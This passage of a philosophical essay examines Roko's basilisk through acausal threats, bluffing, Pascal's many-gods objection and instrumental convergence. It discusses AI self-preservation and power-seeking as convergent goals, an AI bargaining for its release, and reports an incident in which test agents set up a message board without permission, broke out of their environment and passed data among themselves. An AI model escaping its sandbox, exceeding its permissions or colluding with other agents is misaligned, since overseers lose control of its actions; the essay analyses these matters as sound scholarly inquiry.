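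The same problem affects promises. Suppose an AI offers humanity half the universe in return for its release. A woman studies its code, can't make much of it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. She thinks that is a good bet and releases it. But she would have made the same guess about an AI that planned to keep everything, so this AI gains nothing by keeping its word, and if it is selfish it won't. Her guess was far too high because she couldn't tell the two kinds of AI apart. People make a similar mistake when they reason that, since nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, the basilisk has a moderate chance of following through.

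A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI wouldn't torture people anyway if that made them slightly more likely to cooperate. The commenter is right that a slight increase could be enough, because each punishment would use so few of the AI's resources. But the AI's actual policy has to cause the increase, and the commenter doesn't explain how that policy would influence people who can't detect it.

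By one account, someone asked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, whether this could push the chance of punishment below one in a trillion trillion. Soares said that it could, because a superintelligence would know that the person had no way of telling. That is too confident, because the chance of a mistake in the bluffing argument is surely much higher than one in a trillion trillion. The argument gives good grounds for thinking punishment very unlikely, but it can't justify a number that small.

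### Is a rough model enough?

People who take the basilisk seriously reply that a person only has to understand the reasoning that would lead the AI to punish, because most of a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with whether it tortures anyone. They say this reasoning is short enough for humans to follow: if the AI's policy is to punish people who refuse to help, more people will help, so it should punish those who refuse. Humans can therefore model the only part of the AI that matters here. Similarly, nobody can predict every move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen.

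Raemon says that vaguely imagining an AI does not count as simulating it, and that simulating one well enough to make a specific deal would take at least a planet-sized brain. This requirement seems too strong, since a person could simulate only the parts of the AI that matter to the deal. Raemon also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that agents making acausal deals would mostly avoid simulations, and that short proofs would work better. If each agent's simulation of the other has to include the other's simulation of it, the process never ends.

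Suppose Alice and Bob are two agents, and each cooperates if it can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would be enough to make them both cooperate. Payor's lemma shows, in six lines of logic, that both will cooperate. Neither has to simulate the other, so a short argument can lead two very different minds to cooperate. But the proof relies on both agents following this rule. Alice could check that Bob does by reading his code, whereas a person who thinks up a short argument for punishment has no way to check that a future AI will act on it.

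Two pieces of reasoning can also resemble each other without being linked. One test for a link is whether one would have reached a different result if the other had. The two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 pass this test. Suppose that this sum is one line in a company's accounts. Someone who adds the numbers at home will get 7336, just as the accountant does, but she won't learn whether the company made a profit, because other lines could turn a profit into a loss without changing her answer.

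A superintelligence would probably think of the short argument for punishment, since humans did. It would also consider whether its targets could recognise a bluff and what else it could do with the computing power. It might then decide to spare a person who had followed only the short argument and concluded that it would punish her. She would have reached that conclusion whatever the AI decided, so her forecast doesn't depend on its choice. Similarly, Stockfish usually keeps its queen but will sacrifice it in the right position, so someone who knows only its usual play can predict the wrong move.

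Defenders of the basilisk have considered a similar objection, in which the AI runs the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. They answer that, on a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human should expect and what the AI should do, so if the AI can ignore it, the human must have made a mistake. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the threat works, because people often make mistakes about decision theory, and someone who has made this one fears a punishment that won't happen.

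A better reply is that the human and the AI are both trying to work out whether punishment is the best policy for an AI in this position. The AI will presumably get the right answer. If the human also gets it right through good reasoning, her forecast depends on the same facts as the AI's choice. She doesn't have to be right every time. The predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to be right slightly more than half the time, and the AI in the table needs only ten people in a thousand to respond to its real policy.

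Whether punishment is a good policy for the AI depends on how many people can tell if it would carry out its threat or is bluffing. If hardly anyone can, punishment is a bad policy, and people who reason well will realise this and refuse to comply. Punishment becomes a good policy only if enough people are already good at predicting what the AI would do, and there is little sign that they are. One commenter on LessWrong argued that people who have only done loose philosophy, without any mathematics or a specific AI design to work from, are nowhere near being able to make such predictions. Nobody yet has the design of a future superintelligence.

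### Believing in a link that isn't there

People can easily overestimate how similar another mind's reasoning is to their own. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that they were playing a prisoner's dilemma against an agent and gave them a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the agent was to them. Six of the models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never cooperated at higher scores.

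The researchers had made up these scores, and three of the models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In later tests, Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. When models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they consistently rated it high.

Random noise cannot link two players' choices. The models that responded to it acted as if a link existed, and someone who is frightened of the basilisk may be doing the same. Tests of language models aren't direct evidence about people. But a person who imagines how a superintelligence would reason is especially likely to find that it reasons like her, because she made up the reasoning.

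### What the AI could know about us

Some critics argue that the AI and its targets are completely cut off from each other, and that neither has a reason to pay attention to the other because each is only one of at least 10^100 beings, on one rough estimate, that the other could imagine. This may be right about beings in other universes, but Roko's AI would appear on this planet, where it could read old forum posts and bank records to find out who had helped.

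The AI could therefore know a great deal about the people it was threatening. That knowledge doesn't help the threat reach them, because the threat depends on what they know about the AI. (This leaves aside the possibility that they are already in one of its simulations.) An AI that knew every detail of a person's life would also know that she could not tell whether it would punish her.

This could change once advanced AIs exist. Wei Dai, commenting on Raemon's post, agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen after people develop AI, when this argument would no longer apply. AIs might be able to read each other's code, so one that acted on behalf of humans could be in Alice's position, even if no human ever is.

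## If an AI could have any goal, does any action follow?

Roko thought the AI would demand all the money a donor could spare. But even if a future AI would follow through on its threats, and people today could know this, anyone who wanted to comply would still have to know what it would demand. An AI whose goal was to exist might punish people who hadn't helped to build it, but another AI opposed to that one might punish the people who had.

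If an AI could have any goal, then for every possible AI that would punish people for refusing to help it, there is another that would punish them for helping. Someone who helps to avoid punishment by the first therefore risks punishment by the second. If she has no reason to fear one more than the other, the possibility of punishment gives her no reason to do anything in particular. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection because they first raised it against Pascal's wager.

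### Rival gods and rival AIs

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet even for someone who doubts that God exists. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and whatever they give up for it is finite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so believing has an infinite expected value, while not believing has a finite one.

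Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Alan Hájek's article *Pascal’s Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes later versions of the objection. J. L. Mackie pointed out that the one church offering salvation might be that of the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods, since for any number there might be a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. In *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, Mougin and Sober (1994) considered this the only traditional objection that succeeded, because Pascal assumes a particular theology without justifying it.

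However, rival gods weaken the wager less than Diderot's remark suggests. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan considers two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Pascal's reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them. But an atheist misses out on salvation whichever god exists, so she would still do better to pick one. To justify her atheism, the objection has to include a god who saves only unbelievers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a similar figure, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

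The same is true of AIs. Suppose that AIs A and B would each punish everyone who did not help to build it, and that nobody can help both. Each has a one in a million chance of punishing a given person who defies it. The punishment is a harm of 1,000,000,000, and helping is a harm of 10. A third AI, C, is equally likely to carry out its threat to punish anyone who helped A or B.

| Action | Expected loss if only A and B are possible | Expected loss if C is possible too |
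|---|---|---|
| Help A | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| Help B | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| Help neither | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If only A and B are possible, doing nothing is the worst choice, because it offends both of them. It becomes the best choice, by a margin of 10, only if C is also possible. The objection therefore depends on AIs that would punish people for helping, not just on many different AIs that might want help. Someone on LessWrong imagined two AIs that hate each other, one of which tortures anybody who helped the other. A person who helps neither has nothing to fear from that AI.

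### Are some gods likelier than others?

Defenders of Pascal usually reply that the rival gods are not equally probable. Duncan uses two lotteries to explain why this should matter. In each, one marble is drawn from an urn of a million, all black except one white, and the prize is infinite happiness. A ticket in the safe lottery wins if the marble is black, and a ticket in the risky lottery wins if it is white. Both tickets have an infinite expected value, but anyone would take the safe one without hesitating. George Schlesinger therefore proposed that when the expected values are infinite, people should choose the option most likely to win the prize. Duncan gets the same result by replacing infinity with an enormous finite number, *H*.

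We still have to decide which gods are likelier. Jeff Jordan dismissed some of the stranger gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argued that, just as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, we should favour an absolutely perfect being, which is a simpler idea than a being with a favourite number. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, complains that philosophers invent gods with strange motives, a freedom that safety engineers at nuclear power plants don't have. He thinks Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians around 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replied that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined other religions.

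These replies give little support to the basilisk argument. Scriptures are at least presented as reports of what a god has told people, while the tradition behind Roko's AI is a set of forum posts since 2010 whose writers don't claim to have heard from the AI. An engineer who ignored outlandish possibilities would presumably ignore both the basilisk and its opposite.

A better argument appeals to simplicity. People who take the basilisk seriously say that an AI that punishes people for not helping it is more likely than one that punishes people for obeying the first kind. They have a point, because the second AI needs a more elaborate motive. But an AI's motives will depend on how people build and train it, and developers don't choose a design because the threats it might make are simple to describe.

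Bartha (2012) offers a more unusual defence of Pascal in *Many gods, many wagers*. Someone who accepts the wager tries to cultivate belief, so her probabilities change and she has to wager again with the new ones. In a simple version, she multiplies each god's probability by how attractive believing in that god looked in the last round, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose she starts with 60% for one god and 40% for another, and each would reward only his own believers, and the rewards are equal. After one round the probabilities are about 69% and 31%. After four, the first god has more than 99%. Bartha argues that a set of probabilities is worth adopting only if this process would leave it unchanged, and he shows that some sets meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result a kind of vindication of Pascal.

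It would be hard to defend the basilisk this way. Pascal asks people to believe, and practising a religion may well strengthen their belief. Roko's AI wants people to give money to AI research, but giving it is no evidence that an AI will punish those who don't.

The many-gods objection can mean different things when people apply it to AI. Some mean that opposite demands are equally likely, so the threats cancel out. Others mean that nobody has grounds for assigning any probabilities. It can also mean that a threat is pointless if nobody can tell what it demands. These claims need separate treatment because one can be false while another is true.

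### Do opposite threats cancel?

The earlier condition for complying, that the expected harm *p* × *H* exceeds the cost *c*, counts only the danger of refusing. Let *q* be the chance that an AI punishes someone for complying, and suppose that the harm would be the same. The condition becomes:

comply if (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*

Duncan derives the same kind of condition for the wager. Believing is the better bet if the probability of a god who favours believers exceeds the probability of a god who favours unbelievers by more than the worldly loss from believing divided by *H*. When *H* is enormous, almost any such difference is enough.

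Suppose again that *p* is one in a million, *H* is 1,000,000,000 and *c* is 10. Refusing then carries an expected harm of 1,000.

| Chance of punishment for complying (*q*) | Expected harm from complying | Harm avoided by complying | Gain after paying the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0 | −10 |
| 1% lower | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% lower | 900 | 100 | 90 |
| 1% higher | 1,010 | −10 | −20 |

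If *p* and *q* are equal, the threats cancel out, and anyone who complies gives up 10 for nothing. But if *q* is only 1% lower than *p*, complying is worth the 10. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, a difference of 0.001% would be enough. It's very hard to believe anyone could know that the two probabilities match so closely, especially when nobody can say whether *p* is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

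The two harms have to match just as closely. If the AI that punishes helpers would torture them for 1% less time, that makes the same difference as a 1% lower chance of punishment.

An imbalance can also favour refusing. If *q* is 1% higher than *p*, a person who complies loses 20 on average, so the argument would give her a reason to refuse even if complying required no sacrifice. The basilisk argument therefore doesn't succeed just because the probabilities fail to cancel exactly. The calculation then depends on a tiny difference between two tiny probabilities, and whether anyone should act on such a difference is a separate question.

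In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben applies a cancellation argument to the decision to build AI. AI might destroy humanity, which he treats as an infinite loss, but humanity might also die out because it lacked an AI that could have saved it. Leben concludes that if both disasters are plausible, the infinite losses cancel, leaving only AI's ordinary benefits to consider, so people should build it.

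The two infinite losses don't cancel out, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If the losses are very large but finite, they cancel only when the two disasters are equally likely. If building AI brings a 2% chance of extinction and not building it brings a 1% chance, then building it adds one percentage point of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefits Leben lists, such as an end to boredom.

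### When exact equality is reasonable

Sometimes two probabilities should be equal. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks how people can judge actions by their consequences when they can't foresee most of them. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and those children and their descendants will do good and bad things for centuries. Greaves doesn't expect all these effects to actually cancel out, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero. But the helper has no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a tyrant's birth than that walking on will, so Greaves argues that the helper should give the two possibilities exactly the same probability. The unforeseeable effects then make no difference to which action has the better expected consequences.

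Many imaginary threats can be matched with an opposite threat. One possible AI would torture everyone who ever drank tea, and another would torture everyone who never did. There is no evidence for either, so a person deciding whether to drink tea can ignore both.

This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, under which people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictory answers, depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. The chance that the book is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours.

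When the principle is applied to future AIs, the probabilities depend on how the AIs are grouped. Some would punish people for not helping, some would punish people for helping, and some would punish nobody. With three groups, each gets a probability of one third. But one could divide the AIs that punish helpers into those that hate a rival AI and those that want to discourage people from giving in to threats. Each of the four groups then gets a probability of one quarter, so punishment for helping becomes twice as likely as punishment for not helping, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

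Greaves thinks the natural way to divide the possibilities is often clear. With the tea drinkers, simply reversing one threat produces the other, so it makes sense to treat them equally. Punishing people for helping and punishing them for not helping are much less clearly symmetric, because an AI might have quite different reasons for each.

### Future AIs are not random minds

Even if an AI could have any goal, that doesn't mean all goals are equally likely. Similarly, a dog could have any name, but a stranger's dog is much more likely to be called Max than Leonard.

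In a LessWrong discussion, one user argued that there are too many possible AIs for anyone to worry about a particular one. Another replied that people will build future AIs for a purpose rather than pick them at random from all possible minds, and that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be useless for any purpose. Even an AI that destroys the world to make more paperclips, a stock example of AI going wrong, would start out as something somebody wanted.

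The first user objected that nobody can predict how an AI will behave. That is probably true of its exact behaviour, but some broad predictions are easy. For example, companies will mostly build AIs that do economically valuable work, at least until something goes badly wrong.

In another discussion, a person who feared the basilisk made a similar point using the comparison with the chess engine Stockfish. People can tell that Stockfish values a queen more than a pawn, even though they can't predict its moves. The person asked why, then, our inability to predict a superintelligence in detail should make it just as likely to punish people for helping as for not helping.

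The reply was that people have a good theory of chess and have watched many games, whereas they have neither for superintelligences making acausal threats. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know what a superintelligence would do. But the comparison does show that someone far less intelligent than a machine can still have good grounds for a prediction about it. To use the comparison to support the basilisk, one would have to find an equivalent of the rules of chess that makes help more valuable than hindrance to most AIs.

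Building AIs to be useful doesn't obviously make them more likely to punish people who did nothing than people who helped. The user who pointed out that AIs are not random minds also said that even a tiny fraction of all possible minds would be an enormous number of minds. They concluded only that many-gods arguments don't work automatically, and that the argument against the basilisk might still succeed.

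Pairing each AI with another that has the opposite goal doesn't clearly restore the symmetry, because some goals have no natural opposite. Suppose one AI's goal is to fill the universe with planets made of water. The opposite goal might be to prevent such planets from existing, but it's hard to see why anyone would be equally likely to build an AI with that goal.

Another participant in the Stockfish discussion guessed that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group. Developers who partly succeed in giving an AI human values would produce broadly similar AIs, while those who fail could produce almost anything. An AI with roughly human values would probably punish nobody, so if the guess is right, both *p* and *q* are smaller. This weakens the threat, though it doesn't show which chance is larger. If both chances are ten times smaller than in the table, *q* has to be 10%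 lower than *p*, instead of 1%, for complying to be worthwhile.

### Having no idea of the odds

Perhaps people should admit that they can't tell whether *p* or *q* is larger, as Duncan concludes about the wager. He thinks scripture provides some evidence, though extremely weak, for a god who saves only Christians. But he also thinks that a god who gave people too little evidence and then saved only those who withheld belief would be unjust, but less unjust than one who saved only those who believed anyway. Since God is supposed to be morally perfect, this makes the god who favours unbelievers somewhat more plausible.

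Duncan thinks each of these gods has at most a small fraction of a 1% chance of existing. He doesn't believe anybody can weigh scripture against morality precisely enough to find, say, a 0.001% difference between them. So people can't use the wager to decide what to do.

Being unable to compare two chances is different from judging them equal. If someone thinks that *p* and *q* are exactly equal, a small piece of evidence that AIs prefer to be helped should lead her to judge one larger than the other. If she has no idea which is larger, the same evidence may leave her just as unsure as before.

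Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cases of cluelessness. The old lady is a simple case, because the unforeseeable effects of stopping and of walking on are symmetrical. Greaves thinks the principle of indifference doesn't apply in complex cases, where the effects are not symmetrical. The basilisk looks like a complex case, since people can give reasons to expect punishment either way but have no agreed way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even the threats against tea drinkers may be harder to dismiss than they seem.

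Philosophers sometimes represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose that *p* and *q* could each be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 in a million, with *H* and *c* as before. If *p* is at the top of its range and *q* is at the bottom, complying gains 1,490. If the reverse is true, it loses 1,510. The ranges alone don't determine whether a person should comply.

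That depends on the rule she uses to make decisions with ranges:

- A permissive rule allows any action that comes out best on at least one set of probabilities in the range. She may then comply or refuse. Roko's argument was supposed to show that refusing is irrational, so on this rule it fails, although complying isn't irrational either.
- A conservative rule tells her to carry on as she otherwise would unless every set of probabilities favours a change. She should then ignore the threat.
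- A cautious rule compares the worst expected result of each action. Refusing could cost her 2,000 and complying could cost her 2,010, so she should refuse. But if *p* could be as high as 3 in a million, refusing could cost her 3,000, and she should comply.

The cautious rule has a serious drawback here. It makes her decision depend on the highest probability she can't rule out. If she has spent months worrying about one AI, she will probably set that limit higher for it than for an AI she has barely considered. Following the rule would then mean obeying the threat she has thought about most.

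In a related dispute about Pascal's wager, Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager fails if the range of probabilities for God's existence includes zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard replied in 2018 that if God might or might not exist, the range has to lie entirely above zero. Her reply would not answer the many-gods objection to the basilisk, because in the example above, *p* and *q* both lie entirely above zero, but *p* − *q* can still be positive or negative.

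A person who can't tell which danger is greater may still have good reasons to think that an AI would gain nothing by punishing anybody for the past. These reasons put an upper limit on *p*. If that limit is below one in a hundred million, complying isn't worthwhile even if *q* is zero, so she doesn't have to compare *p* with *q*. A larger *H* would require a lower limit.

### A threat with no known demand

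One participant on LessWrong argued that a future AI gains nothing by threatening people who have no idea what it would want them to do. Similarly, a kidnapper who sends a ransom note without naming a sum or saying where to leave the money will not get paid.

This argument gives each AI a reason not to punish anyone, so it lowers both *p* and *q*. Two AIs with opposite demands would both waste resources by punishing people if nobody could tell what either of them wanted. The argument therefore doesn't depend on one danger balancing another.

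The AI in the earlier example has 1,000 possible helpers, each worth 100 units to it, and uses 1 unit on each punishment. Suppose its punishment policy moves 30 people to act, but they have to guess whether it wants help or hindrance, and it loses 100 units for each person who hinders it. If 15 guess right and 15 guess wrong, their actions cancel out, and the AI uses 985 units punishing everybody who didn't help. If 22 guess right and 8 guess wrong, it gains 1,400 units and uses 978 on punishment, so the policy is worthwhile.

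The AI therefore only needs enough people to guess its demand right more often than wrong, though, as with any acausal threat, they must also be responding to its real policy. There is a good argument that the threat is pointless if the demand is completely unknown, but that argument is weaker if the demand is only uncertain.

A person who feared the basilisk suggested that people could identify the AI's demand because one version of the story is much better known than the others. Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. Similarly, an AI might demand what people already expect it to demand, which is help building it.

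But two people who want to meet don't much care where, so the most obvious place suits them both, whereas an AI does care what people do. If it wants them to preserve a particular forest, it gains nothing if they all expect it to want donations to AI research. A famous demand is useful only to an AI that would benefit from it anyway. And as another participant pointed out, what stands out to people who know very little about superintelligence has hardly any influence on which AI comes to exist.

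The problem of the unknown demand would disappear if many different AIs wanted the same thing from people. Hájek notes that rival gods threaten the wager only if they disagree about what a person must do to be saved. If every god saved anyone who lived humbly, people wouldn't need to know which god existed. Similarly, AIs with opposite final goals might want the same thing from people, just as two armies at war both want ammunition. Those who take the basilisk seriously think they have found such a demand, which is to help build the AI, because somebody has to build an AI before it can achieve any goal.

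## Does the AI's need to be built single out an action?

An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips and an AI that wants to get rid of them would both need somebody to build them. As one LessWrong user put it, every AI would benefit from donations to AI research.

This is the most serious reply to the many-gods objection because it doesn't require anyone to guess an AI's goal. It relies only on the fact that every AI has to be built, and it draws on a well-known idea about how intelligent agents behave.

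### Means that suit almost any end

Someone who wants to travel and someone who wants to learn the violin have different final goals, meaning things they want for their own sake, but both may want money as an instrumental goal, because it helps them get those things. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gather computing power and other resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, now called instrumental convergence, its standard form in 2012. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations.

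Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the first with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

Bostrom also holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, which is the assumption behind the many-gods objection. So he thinks we can predict many of an AI's intermediate goals even if we know very little about its final ones.

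His list includes only things an agent could work towards once it exists, so it leaves out coming into existence. Adding it seems natural, though, because a robot that nobody built can't fetch coffee either. To judge that extension, we first need to know how well the original idea holds when an AI's goals could be anything.

### Picking an AI's desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies her. We expect no world to satisfy her better than any other, and each is as likely to exceed the average by a given amount as to fall short by that amount. We also can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected value for her.

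If Sia has just two fixed courses of action, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite. If the values she assigns to results also follow the same bell curve, Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. She values an action with many possible results at the average of her feelings about them, which tends to be middling, so an action with one certain result is more likely to be her favourite or her least favourite. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses among three actions with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

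She also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either choose between two prizes with her current desires, or first change her desires so that she will take the first prize. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives her a third. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

For much the same reason, she leans towards having more choices later. If she must take one of five prizes offered on successive days, she takes the first only if she prefers it to all the others, so she waits four times in five.

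Sia's bias towards options that lead to more choices doesn't always make her want to stay alive, even though she can't make choices once she is dead. In Gallow's example, she can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia will probably play. Gallow concludes that random desires favour desire preservation but don't in general favour survival, resources or most of the other goals on Bostrom's list.

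A reader of Gallow's draft on LessWrong objected that comparing courses of action two at a time can hide convergence. Suppose that 99 out of 100 plans begin with inventing a better tool. Any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, but there is a 99% chance that the best of the hundred begins with inventing the tool. Another reader thought most random desires would make it valuable to gain control of the world early. Gallow was not at all confident about what would happen in that case. He thought the weakest part of his argument was how he assigned probabilities to Sia's desires, but he asked critics to say what they would use instead.

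### A partial defence of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of Bostrom's idea. He also picks goals at random, but he compares situations by the range of results an agent could bring about in them, which he treats as a measure of power. If one situation offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money or computing power, any agent that cares about anything will almost certainly choose the situation with the wider range, and will accept some risk to reach it.

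On this account, survival is a convergent goal. A dead agent can bring about only the result that follows if it does nothing. If it were alive, it could get the same result by choosing to do nothing, and it would have other options too.

Gallow and Tarsney differ here mainly over what an agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia care about anything, so she might prefer being dead to being alive and idle even if the rest of the world were the same. Tarsney treats the two as the same outcome, and admits that this is an idealisation. The idealisation fits an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, because the number is the same whether the AI is idle or dead.

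Tarsney doesn't think his results predict much in practice. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything in the other. Even when one choice leads to more options, an agent isn't always more likely to make it. In one of his examples, an agent can accept one gamble or go on to choose between two others. The second route has more options, but an agent with random goals is equally likely to take either route, because an agent that prefers the first gamble to one of the others prefers it to both. He expects convergence to be a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and Roko's AI is supposed to be such an agent.

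*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow and argues that fears about power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about how AI systems are built and what motivates them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that even Gallow finds a leaning towards keeping one's desires and having more choices. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the objection that convergence may not push AIs as far as destroying humanity, and say that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

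Real systems also provide some evidence. In August 2026, researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported on an incident during tests at OpenAI. More than 1,200 AI agents had received tasks they could not solve legitimately. They set up a message board without permission, and hundreds of them broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that many of their actions served broad purposes, such as getting better internet access because it might help the group. This suggests that AIs may pursue useful resources without being instructed to. But some agents gave up their own working environments to pass data to others, so the incident is poor evidence that each AI will care about its own survival.

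### Would most AIs prefer to exist?

Suppose an AI that nobody has built could, if it existed, steer the world to any one of 99 outcomes, and that without it the world would end up at a hundredth outcome. If the AI's goals are random, there is a 99% chance that its favourite outcome is among the 99. Most possible AIs of this kind would therefore get more of what they want if they existed. This holds even if a different AI would otherwise run the world, since that AI would choose the outcome.

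An AI's existence might not promote its goal. The AI might want the Earth left free of machines, or it might expect another AI to pursue the same goal more competently. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Whether an AI's existence promotes its goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a paperclip-making AI would have a 90% chance of filling the world with paperclips, a rival with the same goal would have a 95% chance, and nobody else would try. The first AI's existence promotes its goal compared with a world that has no AI, but not compared with a world run by the rival.

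It is also odd to attribute a need to something that does not exist. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require even an existing agent to preserve its goals. A woman who gives up on becoming a pianist isn't irrational for no longer practising, because practice was a means to a goal she no longer has. An AI that nobody has built has no goals yet, so it isn't failing to pursue anything. It can judge its existence good only after it is built, and that judgement matters only if it uses a decision theory that chooses policies as if from before it existed.

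Even so, most goal-directed AIs would plausibly be glad to exist. It is harder to say what this would lead them to demand from anybody.

### Each AI wants itself built

An AI gains from its own existence and may lose a great deal if people build a different one. Similarly, two armies at war both want ammunition, but each wants it for its own guns, so a factory owner who supplies one army hasn't done what the other wanted.

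Suppose two rival projects, A and B, are trying to build a superintelligence, and whichever finishes first will prevent the other from ever finishing. Someone helps A, which raises A's chance of success by 5 in a billion. Of that increase, 4 in a billion comes from futures in which B would otherwise have finished first, so B's chance falls by the same amount. The other 1 in a billion comes from futures in which neither project would have succeeded. The help therefore makes it only 1 in a billion more likely that some superintelligence exists, and only that part of its effect serves a demand that the AIs from both projects could share.

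If she splits her help equally, she raises each project's chance by 0.5 in a billion, a tenth of what A would have gained from all her help. A therefore has a strong reason to demand help for itself, and B has a strong reason to punish anybody who obeys.

Suppose each AI punishes people in proportion to how far they fell short of the most they could have done for it. The most this person could do for either AI is raise its chance by 5 in a billion. If she does nothing, she falls short by 5 with both. If she helps A, she falls short by 0 with A but by 9 with B, since she has lowered B's chance by 4 when she could have raised it by 5. If A and B are equally likely to be the one that finally exists, her average shortfall is as follows.

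| What she does | Shortfall for A | Shortfall for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helps A | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Helps B | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Splits her help | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Helping A would remove the whole danger if A were the only possible AI, but if A has a rival, helping removes only a tenth of it. The need to be built does favor helping over doing nothing, but by much less than the slogan "every AI wants to exist" suggests.

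It also matters which project she helps. If A is twice as likely as B to be the AI that exists, then compared with doing nothing, helping A reduces her average shortfall to 3, but helping B increases it to 6.

A shared threat would also be less useful to the AIs. In the earlier example with 1,000 potential helpers, each worth 100 units to the AI, a policy of punishment was worthwhile only if it persuaded at least ten people. If people help AI in general instead of A, each is worth only a tenth as much to A, so the policy has to persuade at least 91.

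A donation could change which AI a project produces, just as Greaves's pedestrian who stops to help an old lady can change which children strangers conceive. If the project starts training a month later, it may use different data or have a new engineer. The resulting AI depends on what everyone did, including people who gave nothing, because a different AI might be running if they had given something. If this AI cares about its own existence, it has as much reason to be grateful to them as to the donors.

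People who take the basilisk seriously reply that a slightly different superintelligence would reason in much the same way, so it makes sense to treat similar AIs as a group. That seems right for AIs that want paperclips made and don't mind which of them makes them. But such an AI wants people to help AIs that share *its goal*, so people would have to know what the goal is, and the appeal to the need to be built was supposed to make that unnecessary.

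### Speed, care or delay

Roko's AI wanted people to hurry to build it, because people die every day that it doesn't exist. Other AIs could have good reasons to want people to slow down.

An AI that expects to run for a billion years would lose only one hundred-millionth of that time by arriving ten years late, so it would accept the delay if that made its existence even one percentage point more likely. Whether delay would make it more likely depends on the sort of AI. An AI with badly chosen goals might exist only because its developers skipped some tests while racing a competitor, so it would want haste. An AI with roughly human values might exist only because researchers had time to work out how to give it those values, so it would want care, and perhaps a long pause.

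These demands can differ even over whether people should make superintelligence more likely. Suppose a campaign to slow AI development raises the careful AI's chance of being built by 3 in a billion and lowers the hasty AI's chance by 6 in a billion. The campaign makes superintelligence less likely overall, but the careful AI still wants people to join it.

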